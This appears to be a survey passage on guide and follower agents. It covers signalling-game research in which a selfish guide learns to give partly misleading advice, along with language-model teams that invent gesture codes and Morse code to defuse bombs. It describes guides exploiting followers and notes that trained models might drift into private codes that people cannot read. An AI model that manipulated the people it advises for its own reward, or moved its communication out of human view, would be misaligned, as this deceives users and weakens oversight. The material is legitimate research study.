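Lin and colleagues extended the problem to many steps with the Markov signalling game. At each step, the guide sees the full state s, while the acting agent sees only a less informative observation o. The guide sends a message m according to π_A(m|s,o), and the acting agent takes an action a according to π_B(a|o,m). As before, the next state depends only on s and a, but each agent now has its own reward function, R_A(s,a) for the guide and R_B(s,a) for the acting agent. Messages affect rewards only through the acting agent's choices.

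The guide learns by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change its network to raise its own return V_A:

∇V_A ∝ E[ W_A(s,a) ( ∇log π_A(m|s,o) + ∇log π_B(a|o,m) ) ]

W_A(s,a) is the guide's expected return after the acting agent takes action a in state s. The first term makes a message more likely if it tends to lead to actions that benefit the guide. For the second term, training differentiates through the acting agent's policy to calculate how a slightly different message would have changed that agent's response. DIAL also connects the two agents' networks this way, but it uses the gradient to increase the acting agent's reward rather than the guide's.

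The first term alone seems unbiased when the acting agent's policy is fixed, although Lin and colleagues argue that it would be biased because it ignores the acting agent's response. Suppose the guide earns 1 if the acting agent goes right, which happens with probability 0.7 on message 1 and 0.4 on message 2. If the guide sends message 1 with probability q, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.3q, so the true slope is 0.3. The ordinary gradient, which compares the average reward after each message, is also 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The second term is better understood as another estimate of the same effect, which may help because it is less noisy. Neither term accounts for what the acting agent will learn from the message, which Lin and colleagues leave for future work.

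A selfish guide also has to keep its advice worth following. The method therefore adds a condition for every message m and every alternative m′:

Σ_s d(s) π_A(m|s,o) Σ_a [ π_B(a|o,m) − π_B(a|o,m′) ] W_B(s,a) ≥ 0

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs, and W_B(s,a) is the acting agent's expected return. Under the condition, an acting agent that receives m must do at least as well with its usual response to m as with its response to m′. In the example with one recommendation, the condition becomes 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0, which gives the same limit of 3/7. Training penalizes the guide for violating the condition. A babbling pair also satisfies it, because all the responses are the same and the difference is zero. The condition therefore rules out harmful advice but does not guarantee useful advice.

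### What the trained guides did

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on recommendation letters. One-third of the students are strong. The company earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every student hired. Honest letters would give each side an average of 1/3 per student. The professor does best by recommending all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones. This earns the professor almost 2/3 per student and the company almost nothing.

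Guides trained without the condition babbled, sending signals that carried no information, and neither side earned anything. Guides trained with it reached the outcome that is best for the professor. Adding the second gradient term made no noticeable difference in this task, so the condition accounts for the improvement. Training with DIAL produced honest letters.

Lin and colleagues say their method does not need the commitment assumption. The professor makes no formal promise, and the company learns from its own reward. But the penalty restrains the professor much as a promise would, and without it the letters became useless. The designers can also choose how honest the professor is. When they increased the penalty or required the company to gain by a larger margin, the difference between letters for strong and weak students became clearer.

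The second task was the grid in which the guide wants a red apple and the acting agent a green one. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and at every step each agent lost reward according to how far the acting agent was from the apple that agent wanted. The second gradient term did matter here. The guide also earned less as the acting agent saw more, with the highest reward when the acting agent saw nothing and the lowest when it saw both its own position and the green apple.

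### Degrees of misalignment, and a price for advice

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, separately varied the conflict between the agents' incentives and how much the acting agent could see. They began with the same letter game, but their professor announced a rule and kept to it for 50 students. The professor learned to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or to do the same with the two messages swapped. On average, the professor earned a reward of 0.54 and the company earned 0.06.

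The main experiment uses a ten-by-ten grid with one apple and one diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere after the acting agent collects it. The acting agent earns 1 per apple and nothing for diamonds. The guide earns cos θ per apple and sin θ per diamond. When θ is 0°, the two agents want the same thing. At 90° the guide cares only about diamonds, and at 180° it loses 1 for every apple. Judging from the reported rewards, both agents also lose about 21 per episode, probably as a penalty for moving.

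At the start of an episode, the guide commits to a probability p. At each step, it recommends the move that is best for the acting agent with probability p, and otherwise the move that is best for itself. The researchers supplied both sets of moves, so the guide only has to learn p. The acting agent learns when to follow the advice. When it ignores the advice, it heads for the nearest apple in view, or moves at random if it sees none.

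In a second version, the guide also asks for a share c of the acting agent's reward. The acting agent can accept this contract, or reject it and go without advice for the episode. The table gives average rewards per episode over ten runs. Without a guide, the acting agent earns −20.8 with low visibility, where it sees one cell in each direction, and 11.7 with high visibility, where it sees five.

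| Visibility | Angle | Acting agent, free advice | Guide, free advice | Acting agent, contract | Guide, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| Low | 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| Low | 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 34.8 |
| Low | 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | −8.4 | −33.9 |
| High | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| High | 45° | 46.6 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| High | 90° | 35.3 | −3.4 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
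| High | 180° | 31.8 | −74.8 | 11.3 | −55.0 |

With free advice and low visibility, the guide typically chose p = 0, always recommending what suited itself. At 90°, the acting agent still did better than it would have alone. Even selfish advice helps an agent that can barely see, if only because the agent passes some apples while following it. With high visibility, the guide had to offer more helpful advice, except when the conflict was severe.

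Sreenivas and Larson derive the lowest value of p that makes the advice worth following:

p_min = (U₀ − V_selfish) / (V_helpful − V_selfish)

U₀ is what the acting agent earns alone, and the other two terms are what it earns by always following selfish advice and by always following helpful advice. At 90°, the acting agent should earn about −17 by always following selfish advice, because the aligned pair picked up about four of the less wanted objects per episode. With low visibility, this puts p_min below zero, so the guide can be entirely selfish. With high visibility, p_min is about 0.41, which should leave the acting agent with 11.7 and the guide with about 25.

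The actual rewards were 35.3 and −3.4, so the acting agent did far better than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the agent follows either all of the advice or none. In the experiment, the agent could follow the advice except when it saw an apple. The guide also draws each recommendation separately, so an agent that always followed the advice would keep changing direction, and its return would not be a simple average of the two extremes.

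Contracts usually raised the guide's reward and lowered the acting agent's, but they can also make the guide more helpful. If the guide switches from selfish to helpful advice, it loses some of its own reward but receives a share c of what the acting agent gains. Switching benefits the guide when c exceeds the guide's loss divided by the acting agent's gain. At 45° with low visibility, this threshold is roughly 0.73, based on the rewards in the table. At angles below 90°, the guide learned to give useful advice in return for a share of at least 0.8.

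At 90° with low visibility, however, contracts reduced the guide's reward from 47.7 to 34.8. A guide that learned perfectly could not have lost reward, since it could always set c to zero, but this one had 36 combinations of p and c to try and apparently failed to find the best. Contracts also wasted some of the total reward. At 0° with low visibility, where the agents had no conflict to resolve, the number of apples fell from 75 to 64, possibly because the acting agent turned down some offers that would have required it to give up a lot of reward and then had to search alone. When it had a better way of searching by itself, the acting agent kept more of its reward.

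### An acting agent that looks ahead

The limit of 3/7 assumes that the acting agent accepts any advice that is worth following now. A far-sighted agent could refuse such advice to get better advice later. In the example with one recommendation, the acting agent is right 70% of the time whether or not it follows the advice, but refusing reduces the guide's reward from 0.6 to zero. If the guide responds by becoming honest, it gets 0.3 and the acting agent is right every time.

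This threat requires the acting agent to anticipate that the guide will adapt. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the guide's policy as fixed, so it has no reason to make such a sacrifice. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Gan and colleagues (2022) that finding the guide's best policy is NP-hard when the acting agent does look ahead, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Lin and colleagues instead have the guide leave the acting agent a clear gain, which it would lose by refusing.

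Lin, Zhu and colleagues treat the problem as bargaining. They point out that the guide in the standard model benefits both from knowing more and from making the first offer. An acting agent that could commit first might announce that it will follow only honest advice. To test this, they asked language models to play self-interested agents in a game with the same payoffs as the recommendation letters. When the guide always made the proposals, it averaged 0.66 with OpenAI's o3, almost the maximum of 2/3. When the two sides took turns, the side whose proposal was accepted averaged 0.49, which is closer to an even split but still above the 0.33 that each side would then get. Each version had only 12 runs, and the models reasoned from a description of the game rather than learning from rewards.

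*On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) studies a guide that commits to a policy for many steps while the acting agent responds only to its current belief. The state changes at random, and the actions do not affect it. If the process starts from its long-run distribution, a guide that cares more about the future never achieves a higher average reward than one that cares less. Information the guide reveals now may still inform the acting agent later, when the guide would prefer the agent to know less.

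### What self-imitation would do under a selfish guide

In the Architect-Builder Problem, the acting agent has no reward. It assumes that the guide shares its goal, so it learns by imitating its own guided behaviour. The consequences of that assumption being false are inferred from how the method works, not from experiments.

Suppose the action is good with probability 0.3, and the acting agent initially takes it with probability 0.7 on message 1 and 0.4 on message 2. A selfish guide would send message 1 every time, whether the action was good or bad. The acting agent would record mostly "take", train on those records, and become more likely to take the action next time. If its response to message 1 weakened, the guide would switch messages, as the guide does in the toy problem of Barde and colleagues. Eventually the acting agent would probably take the action every time.

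The acting agent would then be right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% if it had always refused. The 60% limit would not apply, because it depends on the agent comparing the results of following and refusing. Without a reward, the agent cannot compare them, so the guide has no need to include any truth in its messages.

Training with a well-meaning guide would not remove the risk, because it teaches the acting agent to respond reliably to messages whatever the goal. A new guide with a different goal could learn those responses and use them just as effectively. Some feedback on results would help, even if it came only at the end of each episode. If the acting agent found that it was right 30% of the time when it obeyed and 70% when it refused, it would have a reason to stop obeying, and the guide would have to make its advice worth following again.

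## Language models as guides and followers

The agents in the earlier experiments started without a common language and needed thousands of episodes to build a code. Two language models already share a language, so a guide that knows the answer can write "cut the red wire". The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during the task, so any new code the pair needs has to form within a single conversation and is lost when the conversation ends.

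A language model with fixed weights can still respond differently to the same message, because its response depends on its whole conversation history. That history includes private reasoning that the guide cannot see, so the guide's problem is partially observable. ABIG's guide sends thousands of random messages, but a language model guide has no time to do this and has to rely on what it learned in training about how others respond.

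### Three roles and a channel of gestures

In *SANZARU*, Li, An and Du (2026) removed part of the shared language. They adapted a video game in which three players defuse a bomb, and gave all three roles to copies of one model with separate conversation histories. "Deaf" sees the bomb but cannot hear. "Mute" holds the manual and can only gesture. "Blind" can cut wires but cannot see colours or gestures. Deaf and Mute are guides, each with part of the knowledge, and Blind is the acting agent.

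In the basic puzzle, the colour of a light determines which wire is safe to cut. If the light is green, Deaf tells Mute, who finds in the manual that green means the red wire. Mute gestures this to Deaf, who sees that the red wire is number 3 and tells Blind to cut it. Only Mute's message to Deaf needs a new code. Its gestures come from a set of 42 hand emoji to which the game assigns no meaning, although the models' training data already includes uses of the thumbs-up.

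The agents lose the game if they make a wrong cut or run out of rounds. The limit is between 8 and 24 rounds, and the agents do not know it. The 24 variants of the puzzle add difficulties such as wires that change places, an engraved mark with no name, and printed instructions that contradict the manual. Seven models played 216 episodes each, and the teams won 49% of the 1,512 episodes.

| Model | Extended reasoning | All puzzles | Basic puzzles | Light changes every round |
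|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | On | 86% | 98% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | On | 63% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | On | 55% | 76% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 49% | 71% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | On | 41% | 60% | 11% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | Off | 29% | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | Off | 20% | 27% | 7% |

A changing light is difficult because it changes between Deaf's report and Blind's cut. If the light cycles through green, red and yellow, and Deaf reports green in round 1, the light will be yellow by the time Blind cuts in round 3, so Mute has to look up yellow. Of the 232 losses on these puzzles, 107 included a cut that came too late.

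To measure how much splitting the roles hurt performance, Li and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6-Luna agent the manual, the cutters and a full view of the bomb. It solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 41% for the team. The exception was a group of puzzles in which the agent had to count flashes of light after the early ones had dropped out of its history. On the easier versions of these, the single agent and the team both succeeded 44% of the time.

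### Codes that formed within an episode

The most common code gave each wire its own gesture, usually a hand with the matching number of raised fingers. In one episode, a Gemini-3.8-Flash agent playing Deaf proposed such a code in its first report, and Mute answered with a single gesture in the next round. The team cut all three wires in four rounds.

Other teams, like many players of the co-construction game, used only two gestures, for yes and no. Deaf suggested one wire per round, and Mute accepted or rejected it. With five equally likely wires, finding the right one this way takes 2.8 questions on average, whereas a team with a separate gesture for each wire needs one message. A GPT-5.6-Terra team cut two of three wires using yes and no, then ran out of rounds.

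Repeating a gesture can get a message even to Blind, who perceives every gesture as a blank but can count the blanks. In the Gemini episode, Mute sent Blind two copies of a gesture to indicate wire 2. The message evidently reached Blind, although Li and colleagues classify gestures to Blind as messages that cannot reach their recipient.

Teams using three of the seven models used Morse code. One GPT-5.6-Terra agent spelled out GREEN ORANGE BLUE in 36 dots and dashes, with 14 breaks, without first proposing the code. Its partner recognised it at once, and the team finished in three rounds. The gestures had no agreed meaning, but both agents knew Morse code from training, so they only had to recognise which gestures stood for dots, dashes and breaks.

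More ambitious codes could fail because the agents agreed on too little. A GLM-5.3-Flash team agreed to spell words by row and column in a five-by-five grid of letters, but didn't agree on how to separate letters. Mute sent 138 gestures, and Deaf decoded "TELLBLIN" before losing track. The team then went back to asking one question per round, which worked.

A GPT-5.6-Terra agent encoded the entire manual in 21 gestures but explained the scheme only in its private reasoning, which its partner could not see. The partner took the numbers for positions in a letter grid and reported that they spelled "THE". In the standard grid they give T, H and B, so the partner seems to have filled in a familiar word. It kept asking for more letters until time ran out.

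Teams won 79% of the simplest puzzles, which require one cut. If every cut were an independent attempt with that success rate, teams would complete five cuts 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to teams reusing a code that already works. However, part of the difference comes from averaging over models with unequal success rates. Using each model's own rate raises the prediction to 43%, which leaves a smaller gap for reuse to explain. Even this gap is uncertain, because each model played only nine episodes of each variant.

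### Why the teams lost

Three instances of the language model Opus 5 read each of the 771 lost episodes and identified the decisive error. All three agreed on 616 episodes. A fourth instance resolved disagreements, and a person checked nearly all of its decisions.

| Type of failure | Share of losses | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | About 60% | The team had no shared code, misread its code, told the wrong teammate, or used a code that was too slow |
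| Reasoning | About 25% | Mute named the wrong wire, or the answer was right for a different round |
| Execution | 14% | An agent kept asking for confirmation (83 episodes) or acted before there was an answer (26 episodes) |

Communication failures caused about three-quarters of the losses for Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen-3.8-Flash, mostly because the team never agreed on a code. They caused only 30% of the losses for Gemini-3.8-Flash. When Gemini's teams lost, they usually had a working code but used it to send a wrong answer.

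The agents also made mistakes about one another. In 74% of losses, an agent relied on a guess about what a gesture meant. In 67%, an agent relied on an ability that a teammate lacked, for example by naming a colour to Blind. Li and colleagues did not look for these mistakes in winning episodes, so the figures do not establish that the mistakes caused the losses. They did check both wins and losses for messages sent through a channel that the recipient lacked, such as speech to Deaf, and found them in 19% of losses and 11% of wins, even though the instructions told every agent what its teammates could see and hear.

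### More reasoning and more advice

Extended reasoning lets a model write out private working before it answers. Li and colleagues varied how much of it Qwen-3.8-Flash could do, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each setting had 216 episodes:

| Reasoning allowed | Success | Lost through a wrong action | Lost by running out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 97 | 75 |
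| Up to 4,096 tokens | 31% | 109 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 27 | 60 |

A little reasoning made teams more likely to act but no more accurate, while unlimited reasoning greatly reduced wrong actions. With unlimited reasoning, Qwen would have come third among the seven models instead of last. The ranking therefore depends on the settings as well as the models. Claude-Sonnet-5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might also have done better with reasoning turned on.

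Advice had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6-Luna. Its teams won 41% of episodes both without hints and with the short, general hints used in the main experiment. More specific hints reduced the win rate to 30%, and a full procedure reduced it to 21%. With the procedure, wrong actions fell from 62 to 37, but the number of teams that ran out of rounds rose from 66 to 134. The procedure required the other agents to wait while Deaf invented a code, which may have used up rounds that the team needed later.

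### A guide with the manual, a partner with the controls

When both agents can write freely, they do not need to invent a code, but they still have to exchange the right information. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. The guide has the bomb's manual, while the acting agent sees and handles the bomb. The clock keeps running while the models write, so long messages leave less time to defuse the bomb.

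The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 (27B) and InternVL 3.5 (38B), all without extended reasoning. Pairs of each model attempted ten bombs with three or four puzzles each, and none defused a bomb in real time. The five models together solved 15 puzzles, fewer than the 18 solved by the worst of ten human pairs. The human pairs defused an average of 2.8 bombs out of ten, though they could talk instead of typing. When the clock stopped while the models wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one bomb each.

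Was communication the obstacle? The researchers also used bombs with only one puzzle, stopped the clock, and gave one agent both the manual and the controls. The table shows the share of bombs defused:

| Model | Pair of the same model | One agent with everything |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 13% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 | 11% | 25% |
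| Average | 24% | 25% |

Single agents did better than the average over all pairs (21%), and Parekh and colleagues conclude from this that the communication channel is a source of error. However, that average includes pairs of different models. Compared with pairs of the same model, only Qwen3.5 clearly did better alone. Splitting the roles lowered performance much less here than in SANZARU, mainly because these models could not solve most of the puzzles alone.

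Mixed pairs also had trouble with a puzzle in which the acting agent has to describe unfamiliar symbols, because different models often named them differently. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 called one symbol a smiley face, while Qwen3.5 called it a magnet. In the published results, pairs of the same model solved this puzzle 36% of the time and mixed pairs about 17%. Across all the puzzles, the rates were closer, at 24% and 20%. Agents that share a language may therefore still lack shared names for new things, and two copies of one model have an advantage because they tend to choose the same names.

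The choice of acting agent affected success more than the choice of guide. Average success ranged from 9% to 32% across acting agents and from 16% to 28% across guides. InternVL never exceeded 13% as the acting agent, whichever model guided it, much as ABIG's guide could do little with an unresponsive partner. The models could sometimes succeed without a guide's help because they had learned about the game in training. Single agents without the manual defused 17% of the bombs, compared with 3% for random actions.

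In *COMMA*, Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by rewriting most of the manuals. Their ten puzzles have no time limit, but each conversation is limited to ten turns and three mistakes. Scores include partial credit. Each pair consists of two copies of the same model.

GPT-4o scored 42%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 33% and GPT-4V 28%. LLaMA 3.2, QwenVL and InternVL scored between 20% and 22%, slightly above the 19% for random actions. LLaVA 1.6 and two models trained to reason step by step, R1-OneVision and LLaVA-CoT, scored between 15% and 17%. The reasoning models tended to work on the puzzle alone instead of asking the guide. Reasoning therefore does not always improve cooperation, although it helped Qwen-3.8-Flash in SANZARU.

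OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest published score, 54%, but its scores on the ten puzzles average 44%, so its lead over GPT-4o may be small.

When a person replaced the acting agent and GPT-4o remained the guide, the score rose from 42% to 69%. This again suggests that the acting agent was the weaker member of the pair, but the human players were the researchers who had designed the puzzles. In another test, where GPT-4o agents could see only the latest message, their overall score fell to 36% and their score on a maze puzzle fell from 33% to 3%. Because the model's weights are fixed, a pair can keep track of what it has worked out only through the conversation history.

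### Giving directions on a map

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on a task much like that of the guide and scout, but with messages in English. The guide sees a five-by-five map with a destination and several obstacles. Its partner can move but cannot see the map. The pairs reached the destination within 30 turns in 55 of 100 runs, and successful runs took 20 turns on average. In a typical error, the guide directed its partner into an obstacle shown on the map. Sharing a language made instructions such as "move right" clear, but it did not help with planning.

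In three other tasks, the success rate ranged from 34% for describing abstract shapes to 80% for finding differences between two scenes. The clearest sign of trouble was agents failing to use feedback, for example by resubmitting an answer the program had rejected. This occurred in 79% of unsuccessful conversations and 22% of successful ones. However, unsuccessful conversations were generally longer, which gave the agents more chances to repeat a mistake.

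Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to address the failures they had seen. The agents had to treat their interpretations as hypotheses, test one change at a time, respond to all feedback, and try a different strategy after two failures. On the map task, success rose from 55% to 68% of 50 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Across all four tasks, it rose from 60.5% of 400 runs to 70.5% of 200, which is stronger evidence of an improvement (p = 0.019). The researchers developed and tested the instructions on the same four tasks, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

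These instructions helped GPT-4o, while the detailed hints in SANZARU harmed GPT-5.6-Luna. Hernandez and Wilson told agents how to learn from mistakes, in tasks that allowed them to do so. The SANZARU hints specified who should communicate with whom, in a game that ends with the first wrong action. No experiment has tried both kinds of advice on the same model and task.

Seeing what the partner does can help more than advice, though a guide that sees a mistake still has to give a useful correction. In another map task, from *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the guide describes a route past landmarks and its partner draws it. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, route accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the guide could watch the drawing. It also rose for Claude 4.6 Sonnet (from 0.45 to 0.61) and Llama-4 (from 0.05 to 0.22), but fell for Qwen3.6 (from 0.52 to 0.23).

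### Allowing for what the partner cannot see

A guide that knows too much may give directions that make sense only from its own position. Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, looked for this failure in simulated rooms. The guide knew the position of every object, while its partner could see only two metres ahead. In one episode, the guide wrote that an apple was to its partner's left, but the apple was on the left only from the guide's viewpoint. The partner turned left and hit a wall.

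The guide reached the target in 35 of 100 episodes and its partner in 17. Baek and colleagues conclude that poor communication caused about half of the workable plans to fail, but their results do not establish this. The partner may have failed because it navigated badly, since an agent with full vision reached the target in only 16 episodes when it worked alone. An agent with the partner's limited vision and no guide succeeded in 11 episodes, and a difference of six in 100 could be chance.

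The design also weakens the test, because one Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote both parts in a single conversation containing both the guide's and the partner's information. The model was instructed not to use the guide's knowledge when playing the partner, but nothing prevented it from doing so. The experiment therefore shows how one model writes a dialogue between two characters, rather than how two separate agents deal with a gap in knowledge. The agents in SANZARU had separate histories, so their habit of relying on abilities that teammates lacked is better evidence of the problem.

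The partner could help correct such errors by asking questions. In one successful episode, the guide mentioned a dining table that its partner could not see. The partner replied that it saw a wall and a sofa, and asked where the table was relative to the sofa. The guide then told it to turn right 90 degrees. The partner asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the guide gave about 25 instructions in both.

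Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that questions cause success, but the average for successful episodes comes from only 17 cases, and questions may have been more common in easier rooms. They describe a version in which the partner could not ask questions but give no separate results for it, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

A partner also has to recognise when it needs to ask. Parekh and colleagues showed their five models pictures of the bomb and asked questions that could refer to more than one part. On average, the models noticed the ambiguity only 7% of the time. A question is useful if the answer could change what the agent does next, but asking too often wastes turns, as the 83 teams in SANZARU found when an agent kept asking to confirm an instruction it already had right.

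### Training both roles

These experiments all used models with fixed weights and changed only their roles, instructions, information or reasoning limits. They measure how well general training prepares a model to guide or follow, not how well a pair could learn to cooperate. Parekh and colleagues suggest their game could serve as a training environment, but leave open whether any improvement from training on it would extend to other tasks.

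Reinforcement learning on a shared reward would bring back the credit assignment problem. The two models might also drift away from ordinary language if a private code led to more reward, which could make them hard for a person or another model to work with.
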